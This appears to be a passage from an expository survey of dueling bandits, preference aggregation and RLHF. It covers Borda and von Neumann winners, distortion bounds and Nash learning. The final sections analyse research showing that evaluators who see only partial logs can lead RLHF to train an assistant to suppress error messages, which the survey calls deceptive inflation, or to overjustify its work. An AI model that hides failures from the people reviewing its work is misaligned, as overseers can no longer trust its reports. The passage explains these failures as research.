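An agent can also search for the best option first and then show nothing else. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, report that most dueling algorithms work this way. In Yue and colleagues' version, Interleaved Filter, the agent keeps one candidate and compares it with every remaining option in turn. It drops an option once it is confident that the candidate is better, and replaces the candidate if an option proves better. The agent commits to the last option left.

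Committing to the wrong option could lose up to T, so the algorithm collects enough evidence to keep the chance of doing so below 1/T. The expected loss from mistakes is then at most a constant. But the agent has to know T in advance, and Zoghi and colleagues object that T is hard to set without knowing how many comparisons it will take to find the best option. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) presents a recent method of this kind.

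Interleaved Filter's regret also grows with K and log T, but the guarantee requires stronger assumptions, namely that the options have a complete order from best to worst and that the margins between them behave regularly. For instance, if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must beat C by at least as much as it beats B. The Bradley-Terry model satisfies these conditions. Real search rankers often violated them, and the chance of a complete order fell quickly as Zoghi and colleagues included more rankers.

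### Why duels are an easy game

Gajane and Urvoy study duels in which each option has a hidden gain of 0 or 1 in each round. The agent picks two options and receives the average of their gains, but sees only a win, a loss or a tie. Gajane and Urvoy prove that this is an easy game in the classification of partial monitoring, a framework that lets outcomes vary arbitrarily from round to round, and that its minimax regret is about √T over T rounds.

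Showing A with C gains (m_A + m_C)/2, and showing B with C gains (m_B + m_C)/2. C cancels out, so the difference is (m_A − m_B)/2. A duel between A and B reveals this difference exactly, since it is 1/2 if A wins, −1/2 if A loses and 0 if they tie. If the pairs have no option in common, such as A with B and C with D, the difference is (m_A − m_C)/2 + (m_B − m_D)/2, which can be found from two duels, A against C and B against D.

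This makes every difference observable. For the game to be easy, the agent must also be able to get the information without giving up much reward. Showing A twice or B twice gives no information, because an option always ties with itself. But a duel between A and B earns the average of their rewards, so it is as good as either action when A and B are equally good. If A is better by a small amount ε, each duel earns only ε/2 less than showing A twice, and about 1/ε² duels are enough to tell which is better. The agent never needs the kind of audit that made some games hard, where getting information meant giving up a lot of reward.

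The argument relies on gains being 0 or 1. If they could take any value in between, a win would show which gain was larger but not by how much.

*A Relative Exponential Weighing Algorithm for Adversarial Utility-based Dueling Bandits (extended version)* (Gajane, Urvoy and Clérot, 2015) presents REX3, an algorithm for this setting. It keeps a weight for each option and draws both options in each comparison at random, favouring those with high weights. The winner's weight then goes up and the loser's goes down, with larger changes for options that were less likely to be drawn.

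Suppose REX3 draws A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and B wins a duel between them. B's score for the round is 1/(2 × 0.2) = 2.5, and A's is −1/(2 × 0.8) = −0.625. If B's gain is 1 and A's is 0, such a duel happens with probability 0.32, so B's average score is 0.8. This equals B's gain of 1 minus 0.2, the average gain of the algorithm's own draws. REX3 can therefore estimate how much better B is than its own current behaviour, which is enough for it to improve, even though it cannot estimate B's gain itself.

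REX3's regret is of order √(K ln K × T), and no algorithm can do better than order √(KT). The standard bandit algorithm that REX3 adapts has a guarantee of the same order as REX3's, although it receives the actual gain of whatever it plays. General-purpose partial monitoring algorithms guarantee only order K√T. With K = 100 options, and ignoring constants, that is 100√T, compared with about 21√T for REX3.

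### When there are too many options to list

A ranking method may be a formula with hundreds of adjustable weights. For this case, Yue and Joachims designed an algorithm that keeps a current set of weights and tries a change in a random direction. If the changed version wins the duel, the algorithm moves the weights some distance in that direction, and otherwise it leaves them as they are. Improvements win more often than changes for the worse, so the weights get better on average. After T duels, regret is at most of order T^(3/4) under two conditions. The hidden utility must be concave, which gives it a single peak, and the chance of winning a duel must depend on the difference in utility through an S-shaped curve such as Bradley-Terry's.

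The algorithm had to learn 367 weights for ranking results in a Microsoft search dataset. After ten million comparisons, its ranking scored about 0.596 on a standard measure of ranking quality, while a common method that learned from relevance labels on individual documents scored 0.612. This is impressive for an algorithm that learned only from which ranking won each comparison. But the simulated users were programmed to favour whichever ranking scored higher on that same measure, so the experiment could not have shown whether real clicks follow relevance.

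*Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (Lu, Jadav and colleagues, 2026) again gives a rate of T^(3/4), but allows the losses to change arbitrarily between rounds. Each loss must still be convex, the counterpart of a single-peaked utility, and the curve that links utility to choices must have a known slope where the options are equal.

*Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces* (Sharma, Jain and colleagues, 2026) allows utility to have many peaks and requires only that similar options have similar utility. The agent then has to compare distant regions, and it can't do so by win rate if each region faced different opponents. A region that wins 60% of its duels against weak opponents may be worse than one that wins 45% against strong ones. The algorithm therefore duels every region against one shared reference option, discards regions that do clearly worse, and takes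 the next reference from the best region. It needs an upper limit on how sharply choices respond to utility, and if that limit is set too low, it may discard the region that contains the best option.

### Differences without levels

A shared reference puts all the options on one scale, but the agent still doesn't know which point on the scale is good enough. In an extreme case from Gajane and Urvoy's paper, all duels tie whether every option has a gain of 0 or every option has a gain of 1. They use this case to show that an early partial monitoring algorithm cannot handle duels without modification.

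An agent in either world has no regret, because no option is better than any other. Yet everything it does is worthless in one world and perfect in the other. It cannot work out which world it is in from any number of duels, so it cannot learn whether to carry on or stop.

Even when options differ, comparisons never determine the zero point of utility. *Optimal Top-$k$ Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) therefore requires the utilities to sum to zero. This is a convention that a set of excellent options and a set of terrible ones would both satisfy.

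Suppose the research assistant has five templates for market reports, and relying on a bad report can do the company more harm than having none. Ten thousand comparisons between templates will show which one the manager likes best, but not whether that template is worth 5 units to the company or −5. If it is worth −5, the assistant should write no reports at all.

The solution is to include an option whose value is known, which here could be "no report", with a value of 0. If the manager's choices follow true utility, a template that beats "no report" more than half the time is worth having, and under Bradley-Terry one that beats it 73% of the time is worth about 1 unit. The known value has to come from a source other than the comparisons, such as an audit of an earlier report. The manager must also be able to compare reports with the reference fairly, because a manager who can't see that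 a report is harmful may well prefer it to no report.

*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) is about learning under constraints set by a baseline. A guarantee of doing at least as well as the baseline is useful when people already trust the baseline system, but if nobody knows the baseline's value, the guarantee is one more relative judgment.

### Comparisons that are too easy

The reference also has to be reasonably close in value to the options. Under Bradley-Terry, an option 10 units better than the reference loses about one duel in 22,000, and an option 12 units better loses about one in 163,000. After a thousand straight wins, the agent knows that the option is much better than the reference but has hardly any evidence about whether the gap is 10 or 12.

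Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, call this problem *saturation*. It matters when the agent uses each comparison to predict the utility of other options, as a reward model does. If utilities range from −B to B, many earlier regret bounds contain a factor of roughly e^(2B), or about 22,000 when B = 5.

Their algorithm reduces the problem by choosing opponents carefully. One contestant, a, is the option that looks best under the current estimate r₁. To find the other, the algorithm considers every utility function r that fits the past comparisons reasonably well, and picks the option b and function r that maximise

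2r(b) − r₁(b) − 2r(a).

This is equivalent to adding b's estimated utility and twice the amount by which b's advantage over a might plausibly exceed the estimate. An obviously bad option scores low on the first term, and an option that the agent already understands scores low on the second. The exponential factor then multiplies only a term that grows as log T, so it matters less as the agent gains experience. The proof assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the true utility function is among those the algorithm considers.

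### Late, missing and unrepeatable judgments

Most dueling algorithms require each judgment before the next round, but a manager comparing two reports may take weeks to reply, or never reply. In *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the agent waits for a fixed number of rounds and treats any later judgment as missing. It counts a missing judgment as a loss for the first option, then corrects for this by giving extra weight to the wins that do arrive. If the first option wins 60% of duels and 80% of judgments arrive, the agent sees wins in 48% of rounds. Counting each as 1.25 wins brings the figure back to 60%.

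When utilities are linear in known features, regret still grows as √T, multiplied by the length of the wait and divided by the probability that a judgment arrives. The agent must know that probability, and it must not depend on what the judgment is. If managers replied mainly when they disliked the first report, the correction for missing judgments would be wrong.

Another difficulty is that the same algorithm can choose different pairs to compare each time someone runs it, because a few chance results early on can change which pairs it picks later. This is likely with duels, since an agent with low regret mostly compares nearly equal options, and the results are close to coin tosses. Deb, Saha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Replicable Dueling Bandits* that the choice of pairs determines what data a reward model learns from, so nobody can properly audit a result that depends on such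 accidents.

Two runs with the same random seed, but fresh answers from evaluators, must choose the same pair of options in every round with probability at least 1 − ρ. The algorithm therefore rounds its estimates to a randomly placed grid that both runs share, and uses only the rounded values to eliminate options. If two runs estimate an option's winning rate at 0.512 and 0.508, and the grid points are 0.05 apart, the rounded values differ only 8% of the time.

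Replicability greatly increases regret because the estimates have to be very precise. Under the regularity conditions that Interleaved Filter requires, it multiplies regret by about K²/ρ², which is 40,000 for K = 10 options and ρ = 0.05, ignoring constant factors. Under a weaker condition on the margins, the factor contains K⁴. Even when two runs agree, both may be wrong, because evaluators with a consistent bias will bias both runs in the same way.

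### Credit over many steps

In a task with many steps, the judgment usually concerns the result as a whole, and the agent has to work out which actions were responsible. RLHF normally does this by fitting a reward model. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) does it without one. The agent makes several attempts from the same starting point. At chosen moments, an evaluator compares every pair of attempts still in progress by what happened from that moment on. Each attempt's action at that moment is scored by the attempt's average result, counting 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If eight attempts are still in progress and one beats five others and loses to two, its action scores (5 − 2)/7, or about 0.43.

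An attempt may win because it was already in a better position. Yu therefore trains a second model on the same comparisons to predict the result from the two positions alone, and subtracts that prediction.

Across six simulated environments, comparisons worked about as well as equally detailed numerical returns, and a tenth of the comparisons was enough if the evaluator compared all pairs at a few moments. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, comparisons did not match a standard algorithm with full numerical rewards. LLM judges were 7 to 10 percentage points more accurate when comparing attempts than when scoring them, and the stronger judge benefited more. This contrasts with the earlier evidence that comparing can make such judges less reliable. In a landing task, agents that Yu trained entirely on an LLM judge's comparisons learned a requirement that the hand-written reward had left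 out, but they landed far less often than agents trained on error-free comparisons. Early in training, nearly all attempts failed in similar ways, and the judge could hardly tell them apart.

Yu proves that the method ranks actions correctly when their results are predictable, but not when they depend on chance. Suppose a safe action always yields 0, and a risky one yields 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise. The risky action wins 90% of comparisons, so the method ranks it higher, although its average yield is −1.1. This happens even though the evaluator makes no mistakes, because counting wins doesn't measure how bad the losses are. That could matter a great deal for an agent whose rare failures are severe.

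### When choices do not follow true utility

All these guarantees define the best option by evaluators' choices, or by a hidden utility assumed to produce those choices, rather than by what the options are actually worth. Suppose the manager prefers a confident template to a careful one in 60% of duels, but the confident template is worth 7 units per report and the careful one is worth 10. RUCB would treat the confident template like option A in the earlier example. Over a million reports, its regret as the theorem measures it would be about 35, but the company would lose nearly 3 million units compared with always using the careful template.

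Some of a judge's errors do little harm. Yu shows that a tendency to pick whichever attempt comes first doesn't change the average update, as long as the order is unrelated to the actions. In the experiments, mistakes between nearly equal attempts also had little effect, even when 25% of the labels were wrong. The method collapsed when the same share of mistakes was spread evenly over all comparisons. A preference for confident prose differs from all these errors because it favours the same template in every comparison.

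## What is the best action when evaluators disagree or contradict themselves?

RUCB and many other dueling algorithms assume that some option beats all the others. Suppose instead that the research assistant has three templates for market reports, and that readers' choices between them give this preference matrix:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

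Readers prefer template A to template B 60% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 90% of the time. Whichever template the assistant chooses, there is another that most readers prefer.

Such a cycle can arise even when each person is consistent. If one manager ranks the templates A, B, C, another B, C, A, and another C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. But disagreement alone can't produce the table above. Someone with a consistent ranking can hold at most two of the preferences "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so among consistent people the three percentages add up to at most 200%. Here they add up to 220%, so if the same people judged every pair, at least 20% of them contradicted themselves.

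Estimates vary on how common cycles are. Nearly every set of search rankers in the RUCB experiments had an option that beat all the others. But when Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) simulated users looking for general information on a broad topic in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, the chance of such an option fell rapidly as they added rankers. Without such an option, an algorithm that relies on one may never reach a decision, as Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2015) warn in *Copeland Dueling Bandits*. With enough evidence about the three templates, RUCB would rule out all of them as champions, pick one at random and continue dueling.

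### Four definitions of the winner

This table has no *Condorcet winner*, since no template beats both of the others.

The *Copeland winner* is the option that beats the most other options, regardless of margin. Each template beats exactly one other, so all three tie.

The *Borda winner* has the highest average chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. The averages are 0.35 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.60 for C, so C is the Borda winner. Hilgendorf (2018), in *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments*, notes that even when a Condorcet winner exists, the Borda winner can be a different option. For example, suppose one option beats each of two rivals 51% of the time, and one of those rivals beats the other 99% of the time. The first option is the Condorcet winner, but the stronger rival has the higher average.

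The *von Neumann winner*, which Dudík and colleagues introduced to this field, is a random mixture of options that no option beats more than half the time. Let the assistant play A, B and C with chances a, b and c. A's chance of beating B is 0.1 above one half, B's chance of beating C is 0.2 above, and C's chance of beating A is 0.4 above. The mixture holds its own against each template if

- against A: 0.4c ≥ 0.1b
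- against B: 0.1a ≥ 0.2c
- against C: 0.2b ≥ 0.4a

These conditions require b to be at most 4c, 4c at most 2a, and 2a at most b, so b, 4c and 2a must be equal. Since the chances add up to 1, the assistant should play A with chance 2/7, B with 4/7 and C with 1/7. Against A, for example, the mixture wins with chance (2/7 × 0.5) + (4/7 × 0.4) + (1/7 × 0.9) = 1/2.

C is the Borda winner but has the smallest share of the mixture. Its average is high because it easily beats A, but an assistant that always used C would lose to B 70% of the time.

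Every preference matrix has a von Neumann winner, a mixture of options that does not lose on average to any option. Dudík and colleagues prove this by treating the matrix as a game in which two players each pick an option and the winner of the duel scores. The game is the same for both players, so von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a mixture exists. If there is a Condorcet winner, the mixture consists of that option alone. An agent can look for the mixture by running two copies of a bandit algorithm against each other and rewarding each copy for the duels it wins. Among more than a million matrices from search data, no mixture used more than five options.

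### What a copy changes

If the assistant adds a fourth template identical to B except for its name, two of the winners change even though no reader's opinion has changed.

| | Before | After copying B |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | A, B and C tie | A |
| Borda | C (0.60) | B and its copy (0.53 each) |
| von Neumann | A 2/7, B 4/7, C 1/7 | A 2/7, B and its copy 4/7 between them, C 1/7 |

A now beats two options instead of one, so it is the only Copeland winner. C meets a strong opponent more often, so its Borda average drops to 0.50. The mixture is still unbeaten because the copy does exactly as well against it as B does. Language models can write many nearly identical answers to the same question, so a rule that is sensitive to copies may pick a winner partly because of how often the model repeated itself.

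### What a pooled vote hides

All four definitions use only the chances of winning, which can hide how strongly each evaluator prefers one option. Suppose two evaluators each value template A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, while a third values A at 0 and B at 1. A wins two votes to one, but B has the higher average value, 0.67 compared with 0.40.

Now change the third evaluator's values to 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B. The votes are the same, but A has the higher average, 0.57 against 0.53. If evaluators always choose what they value more, the agent can't tell these cases apart from any number of votes. (Comparing averages also assumes that one person's 0.6 means as much as another's, which someone has to justify separately.)

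Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyse what RLHF does with such data. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgment but is not given to the reward model, such as who the evaluator was or which criterion they applied. They assume that evaluators always pick the option with the higher utility in their context, that there are unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and that the reward model can give any option any score.

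Under these assumptions, a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks options by their Borda averages. RLHF with no penalty for moving away from the starting model would therefore choose C in the example above, and switch to B once someone added the copy.

Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on university admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from poorer families. Suppose the information raises utility by 0.9 for the 20% of users who could get the grant and lowers it by 0.05 for everyone else, because it wastes their time. Including it raises average utility by 0.14, but 80% of users prefer answers without it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

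The reward model ranks options by average utility if hidden context acts like independent noise with the same distribution for every option. It can misrank them when some options divide people more than others do. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no deterministic algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility, even from unlimited comparisons. They don't think discounting strong preferences is always bad, since a system that catered to whoever held the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

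Borda counting also rewards dishonesty. If C is B's main rival, an evaluator who wants B to win can vote for A over C, even though they think C is better, to lower C's average.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose having the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer, so that a wide range reveals disagreement. They tried this on a dataset in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. When shown pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick a chatbot, a standard reward model preferred the harmful response 25% of the time. Judging each answer by a score near the bottom of its range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The improvement came from using these low scores, because the same model preferred the harmful response 32% of the time when answers were judged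 by their average scores.

### How large the loss can be

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that people choose less predictably. Each person has their own utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with utility differences multiplied by a number β that is the same for everyone. The larger β is, the more reliably people choose what they prefer.

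Inconsistency is useful here because people make more mistakes when they care less, so their choices reveal something about how strongly they feel. More reliable evaluators reveal less of this. At β = 5, the two evaluators who slightly prefer A choose it only 62% of the time, while the one who strongly prefers B almost always chooses B, so B wins 58% of comparisons overall. At β = 20, where the evaluators are more reliable, the first two choose A 88% of the time and A wins 59% of comparisons overall.

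*Distortion* is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, in the worst case over all possible populations. If each person provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

however many people take part. Gölz and colleagues suggest β = 4.6, which means that someone choosing between the best and worst possible options picks the worst 1% of the time. The limit is then 2.34, so even the best method may achieve only 43% of the possible average.

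The proof uses an example with one good option among many mediocre ones. At β = 4.6, suppose 19% of people value the special option at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value it at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The minority chooses the special option almost every time, and the majority often chooses it by mistake because their preference against it is weak, so every pair of options splits the vote evenly. The special option has an average utility of 0.19 and the others 0.08, but no one can tell from the comparisons which option is special. Making the majority's preference weaker and the minority smaller raises the ratio of these averages to 2.34.

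RLHF can do much worse than this limit. If the trained model may move any distance from its starting point, RLHF's distortion is at least about β for large β, and at most the square of the limit above. If that distance is restricted, the distortion can grow exponentially in β. For example, suppose 4% of people value answer b at 1 and everything else at 0, the other 96% value c at 1, a at 0.22 and b at 0, and nearly all comparisons involve c. At β = 4.6, b beats c 4.9% of the time and a beats c 4.6% of the time, so the reward model scores b above a. If the starting model hardly ever writes c and has to stay close to its old behaviour, RLHF will choose b, even though a beats b in 70% of direct comparisons and has five times the average utility.

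This example depends on people comparing answers that the model seldom gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared answers match the starting model's output. They also note that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes, fits the same formula to its data. Its top model therefore may not be the one that serves users best on average.

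### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) applies the von Neumann winner to language models. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts the chance that a random person prefers one to the other. The preference model does not assume the Bradley-Terry formula, so it can represent cycles. The goal is to find a policy, or way of answering, that no other policy beats more than half the time. During training, the preference model compares the language model's answer with one from a blend of the current and original language models, and the reward is the predicted chance that the language model's answer is preferred.

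In one example, there are three types of people in almost equal numbers, and their preferences form a cycle over three answers. RLHF always gives the same answer, and a tiny change in the sizes of the groups makes it switch to another. Nash learning gives each answer about a third of the time, and a small change in group sizes shifts these shares only slightly.

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest possible distortion, 2.34 at β = 4.6, whichever pairs people compare and however close the model must stay to its starting point. The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons with every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Under their assumptions, this means its own average utility is at least 1/2.34 of that policy's. But the guarantee weakens as β grows, and when people always choose what they prefer, Nash learning picks A in the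 two-to-one vote, as RLHF does.

There is less evidence that it works better in practice. In a test on summarising text, Munos and colleagues found that their best Nash model beat an RLHF model about 60% of the time, with another language model as the judge. They say the test was not meant to show that either method is superior. Training also has problems. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that the usual penalty for moving away from the original model biases the result away from the true equilibrium. But Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* that the standard iterative method may explore far too little when the penalty is weakened. They propose a version that explores deliberately.

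Sometimes different people can be given different answers. If the assistant knew which of the three evaluators it was writing for, it could give A to two of them and B to the other, for an average of 0.73, which is higher than either template achieves alone. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) does this for groups that may overlap, such as age groups and parents. The paper uses 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. In the group where the paper's method did worst, the best fixed mix of coffees for that group gave 1.08 times the utility that the method did. The corresponding ratio was 1.28 for Nash learning and 1.12 for serving coffees at random. Nash learning raised average utility for the whole population but lowered it for several groups.

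This works only if the system knows who belongs to which group and different people can receive different things. A company that has to adopt one strategy can't give each manager their favourite.

### Noise or different standards?

On one view, disagreement is noise around a right answer. Lv and colleagues treated it this way when they used their experts' majority verdict. If each of three experts independently picks the better report 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time, and adding experts raises that figure. On the other view, evaluators may reasonably apply different standards. Adding evaluators then gives a better estimate of how many people hold each standard, but it can't show which standard the agent should serve.

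Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) argue for the second view in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*. They studied nine experts who scored business proposals on six dimensions, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. To imitate each expert, they fine-tuned a language model with eight billion parameters on a few of that expert's scores. It matched the rest exactly between 22% and 46% of the time, depending on the expert. They also tried editing the model directly with information about each expert, but adding the expert's stated criteria made the imitation worse for seven of the nine. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words, and that a single stable standard may not exist.

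Some of their evidence fits the noise view just as well. When experts scored proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, and the rest had moved by one point. An expert whose score moved may have changed standards or been unsure both times. The shares that rose, fell and stayed the same are all multiples of one eighth, so they could come from as few as eight scores. A small model's failure to imitate an expert is also weak evidence about that expert's standards. A more direct test would check whether experts' scores differ more from each other's than from their own earlier scores.

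The best action probably depends on what the evaluators are judging. The edited model matched experts' scores for technical validity 36% of the time but those for innovativeness only 4% of the time. Lin and colleagues attribute such gaps to the outside knowledge and value judgments that some dimensions require. If two experts disagree about whether a product will find buyers, sales could eventually prove one of them wrong, but if they disagree only about how much novelty matters, both could still hold their positions after seeing the sales. An agent that sees only which proposal each expert prefers can't tell these two kinds of disagreement apart.

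## What goes wrong when the evaluator sees only part of what happened?

An evaluator with clear and consistent standards can still judge wrongly if they can't see part of the agent's work. For example, when ChatGPT reads web pages to answer a question, the user rates the answer without seeing those pages. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues analyse mathematically what RLHF learns from such evaluators.

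In their model, the agent sees the full state of its surroundings at every step, while the evaluator sees only an observation of it, such as a line in a log. A complete sequence of states is a history, s. Its *return*, G(s), is the total reward of those states by the evaluator's own standards, and it plays the part of true utility. From the observations o, the evaluator forms a belief B(s | o), the probability that history s lies behind them. The belief may be well founded or foolish. The evaluator then values the observations at the return they expect,

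V(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s),

where the sum runs over all histories. When comparing two sets of observations, they choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, with V in place of utility.

Standard RLHF leaves out the evaluator's belief and assumes that they saw both histories in full. If they choose one over the other 73% of the time, it infers that the true returns differ by 1, when the difference of 1 is actually in V. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model therefore learns V(O(s)), where O(s) is what the evaluator sees of history s. This is the *apparent return*, or how good a course of action looks to an evaluator who sees only part of it. Training then finds the policy with the highest average apparent return, whether or not its true return is high.

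### Hiding an error message

Suppose an AI assistant is setting up a user's computer. It has installed the graphics drivers, which is worth 1 unit. It can stop there or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. Success adds 10 units and failure subtracts 5. The evaluator reads only the log. The assistant can suppress error messages by adding a few characters to the installation command, so that a failed attempt leaves no trace in the log. The evaluator would dislike a hidden failure 1 unit more than an open one.

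If the installation succeeds half the time, an evaluator who sees only the drivers in the log thinks the assistant is as likely to have hidden a failure as to have stopped.

| After installing the drivers | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA openly | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 |

An open attempt is worth 11 if it succeeds and −4 if it fails, and the evaluator can see which happened. A hidden attempt is worth 11 or −5, but when it fails, the evaluator sees only a log with no error messages and can't tell whether the assistant failed or stopped. They therefore value that log at −2, halfway between 1 for stopping and −5 for a hidden failure. This makes hiding errors look best to the evaluator, so RLHF will teach the assistant to hide them.

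More suspicion from the evaluator would discourage hiding errors. If the evaluator thinks a silent log hides a failure with probability q, they value the log at 1 − 6q, compared with −4 for a visible failure. Hiding errors stops improving the assistant's evaluation only when q is above 5/6. If the evaluator's extra dislike of hidden failures is r units instead of 1, the threshold is 5/(5 + r), so an evaluator with a stronger dislike needs less suspicion. When Lang and colleagues ran RLHF with a simulated evaluator, the assistant's behaviour switched exactly at the threshold given by this formula.

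The incentive extends to events that the agent did not cause. In another of their examples, an episode sometimes begins badly by chance, and the trained agent gives up reward to hide the bad start.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The *overestimation error* of a history is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it does not. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which the true return exceeds the apparent return, or zero if it does not. A policy's overestimation and underestimation errors are the averages of these amounts over the histories it produces. In the CUDA example, the evaluator overestimates a hidden failure by 3 units, and hidden failures occur half the time, so the policy of hiding errors has an average overestimation error of 1.5.

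A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent return than the truly best policy. Hiding errors meets both conditions, since installing openly has no overestimation error and an apparent return of only 3.5. A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error and a lower true return than the truly best policy.

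In an interview with Filan (2024) for *33*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Scott Emmons, one of Lang's co-authors, explained both terms using a childhood chore. When told to clean the house, he could sweep dirt under the couch, so that his parents would think the house was cleaner than it was. Or he could keep carrying the broom through the living room, where they were watching television, to show them he was working. This gave them accurate information, but it wasted time and disturbed them.

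Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. Emmons said the definitions are deliberately independent of what the agent knows or plans, so they also cover behaviour learned by trial and error. This makes them suitable for RLHF, which reinforces whatever behaviour gets approval.

The main theorem concerns a policy that maximises apparent return but not true return. If the truly best policy does not also maximise apparent return, the first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof starts from an identity that holds for every history:

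overestimation error − underestimation error = apparent return − true return.

The equation holds because at least one of the two errors is always zero, so it also holds for averages. The trained policy has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the best policy, which makes the right-hand side larger. The left-hand side must then be larger too, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation together with the higher apparent return is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with the lower true return is called overjustification.

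*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality requiring that the trained policy gain at least as much from evaluation error as it loses in true return. For example, a policy that hides CUDA errors gains 1.5 units from evaluation error and loses 0.5 units of true return.

The theorem classifies failures, but experiments are needed to find out how common or serious they are. A policy can be good even if the evaluator misjudges it on average. Lang and colleagues give an example in which the best policy looks better than it is. In another, the evaluator can't tell an excellent action from a disastrous one, so the agent learns to take a mediocre action that the evaluator slightly underrates.

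Filan also questioned using the best policy as the baseline. If that policy kept people unusually well informed, an ordinary policy might count as deceptive by comparison. Emmons replied that the team had considered letting users of the definition choose their own baseline, but that the choice affected the definition's meaning too much. He also thought the theorem would fail for an arbitrary baseline. The proof does work, though, for any baseline that is actually better than the trained policy but looks worse.

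### Showing the work at a cost

In a second example, the assistant has installed the programming language Python and can try to add NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, the installer records only errors, so the log looks the same whether the assistant installs NumPy successfully or stops after Python. The assistant can switch on verbose logging, which proves that the installation worked but fills the log with output the evaluator would rather not see.

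Compared with having Python alone, a successful installation adds 5 units of value, a failure subtracts 1, and verbose output after a success subtracts 1. The installation again succeeds half the time. The apparent returns depend on how likely the evaluator thinks a quiet success is when the log shows only Python.

| After installing Python | True return | Apparent return at 10% trust | Apparent return at 90% trust |
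|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Install NumPy quietly | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install NumPy with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

At 10% trust, RLHF teaches the assistant to use verbose logging, which is overjustification. The result switches at 30%, and at 90% trust RLHF teaches the assistant to stop, because the evaluator credits it with an installation that never happened. Quiet installation is actually the best option, but RLHF doesn't teach it at any level of trust, because to the evaluator a successful quiet installation looks exactly like stopping and a failed one looks worse.

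Stopping at 90% trust meets the definitions of both deceptive inflation and overjustification. The assistant no longer does good work that the evaluator would underrate, so the underestimation error and the true return both fall. The formal meaning of overjustification is broader than the everyday one because it includes an agent that has shown the evaluator nothing.

Extra suspicion can also do harm. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing successfully, so that stopping after the drivers is worth 1 unit and an open attempt is worth −2.5 on average. If the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure, it values stopping at −4.4 on average and a hidden attempt at −2.86. Both are below −2.5, so the assistant makes an open attempt that will probably fail, because a visible error shows that it isn't hiding one. Stopping is best whenever the chance of success is above zero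 but below one third, but RLHF won't produce it at any level of suspicion, because a hidden attempt either succeeds visibly or leaves the same log as stopping, and so always looks better.

Filan suggested that overjustification is a drawback of guarding against deception, and Emmons agreed that people could see it that way. The tradeoff may still be worthwhile, because the model counts only the return from the task. It leaves out the value of what people learn about the agent, which might help them correct it later.

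Lang and colleagues show that evaluators sometimes can't avoid these problems even if they stop basing their choices on their honest expectations. Suppose an excellent method occasionally leaves a visible error, a mediocre method never does, and their logs are otherwise identical. If evaluators favour the clean log, the agent learns the mediocre method, which produces it every time, but if they favour the log with the error, the agent learns to produce errors. However evaluators choose between the two logs, they can't give the agent a reason to prefer the excellent method.

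### Inferring returns from known beliefs

Part of the trouble is that standard RLHF makes a false assumption about what the evaluator saw. If the learner is given exactly what the evaluator believes after each possible log, it can look for a return function that would lead someone with those beliefs to make the evaluator's choices, instead of treating V as the return of the actual history.

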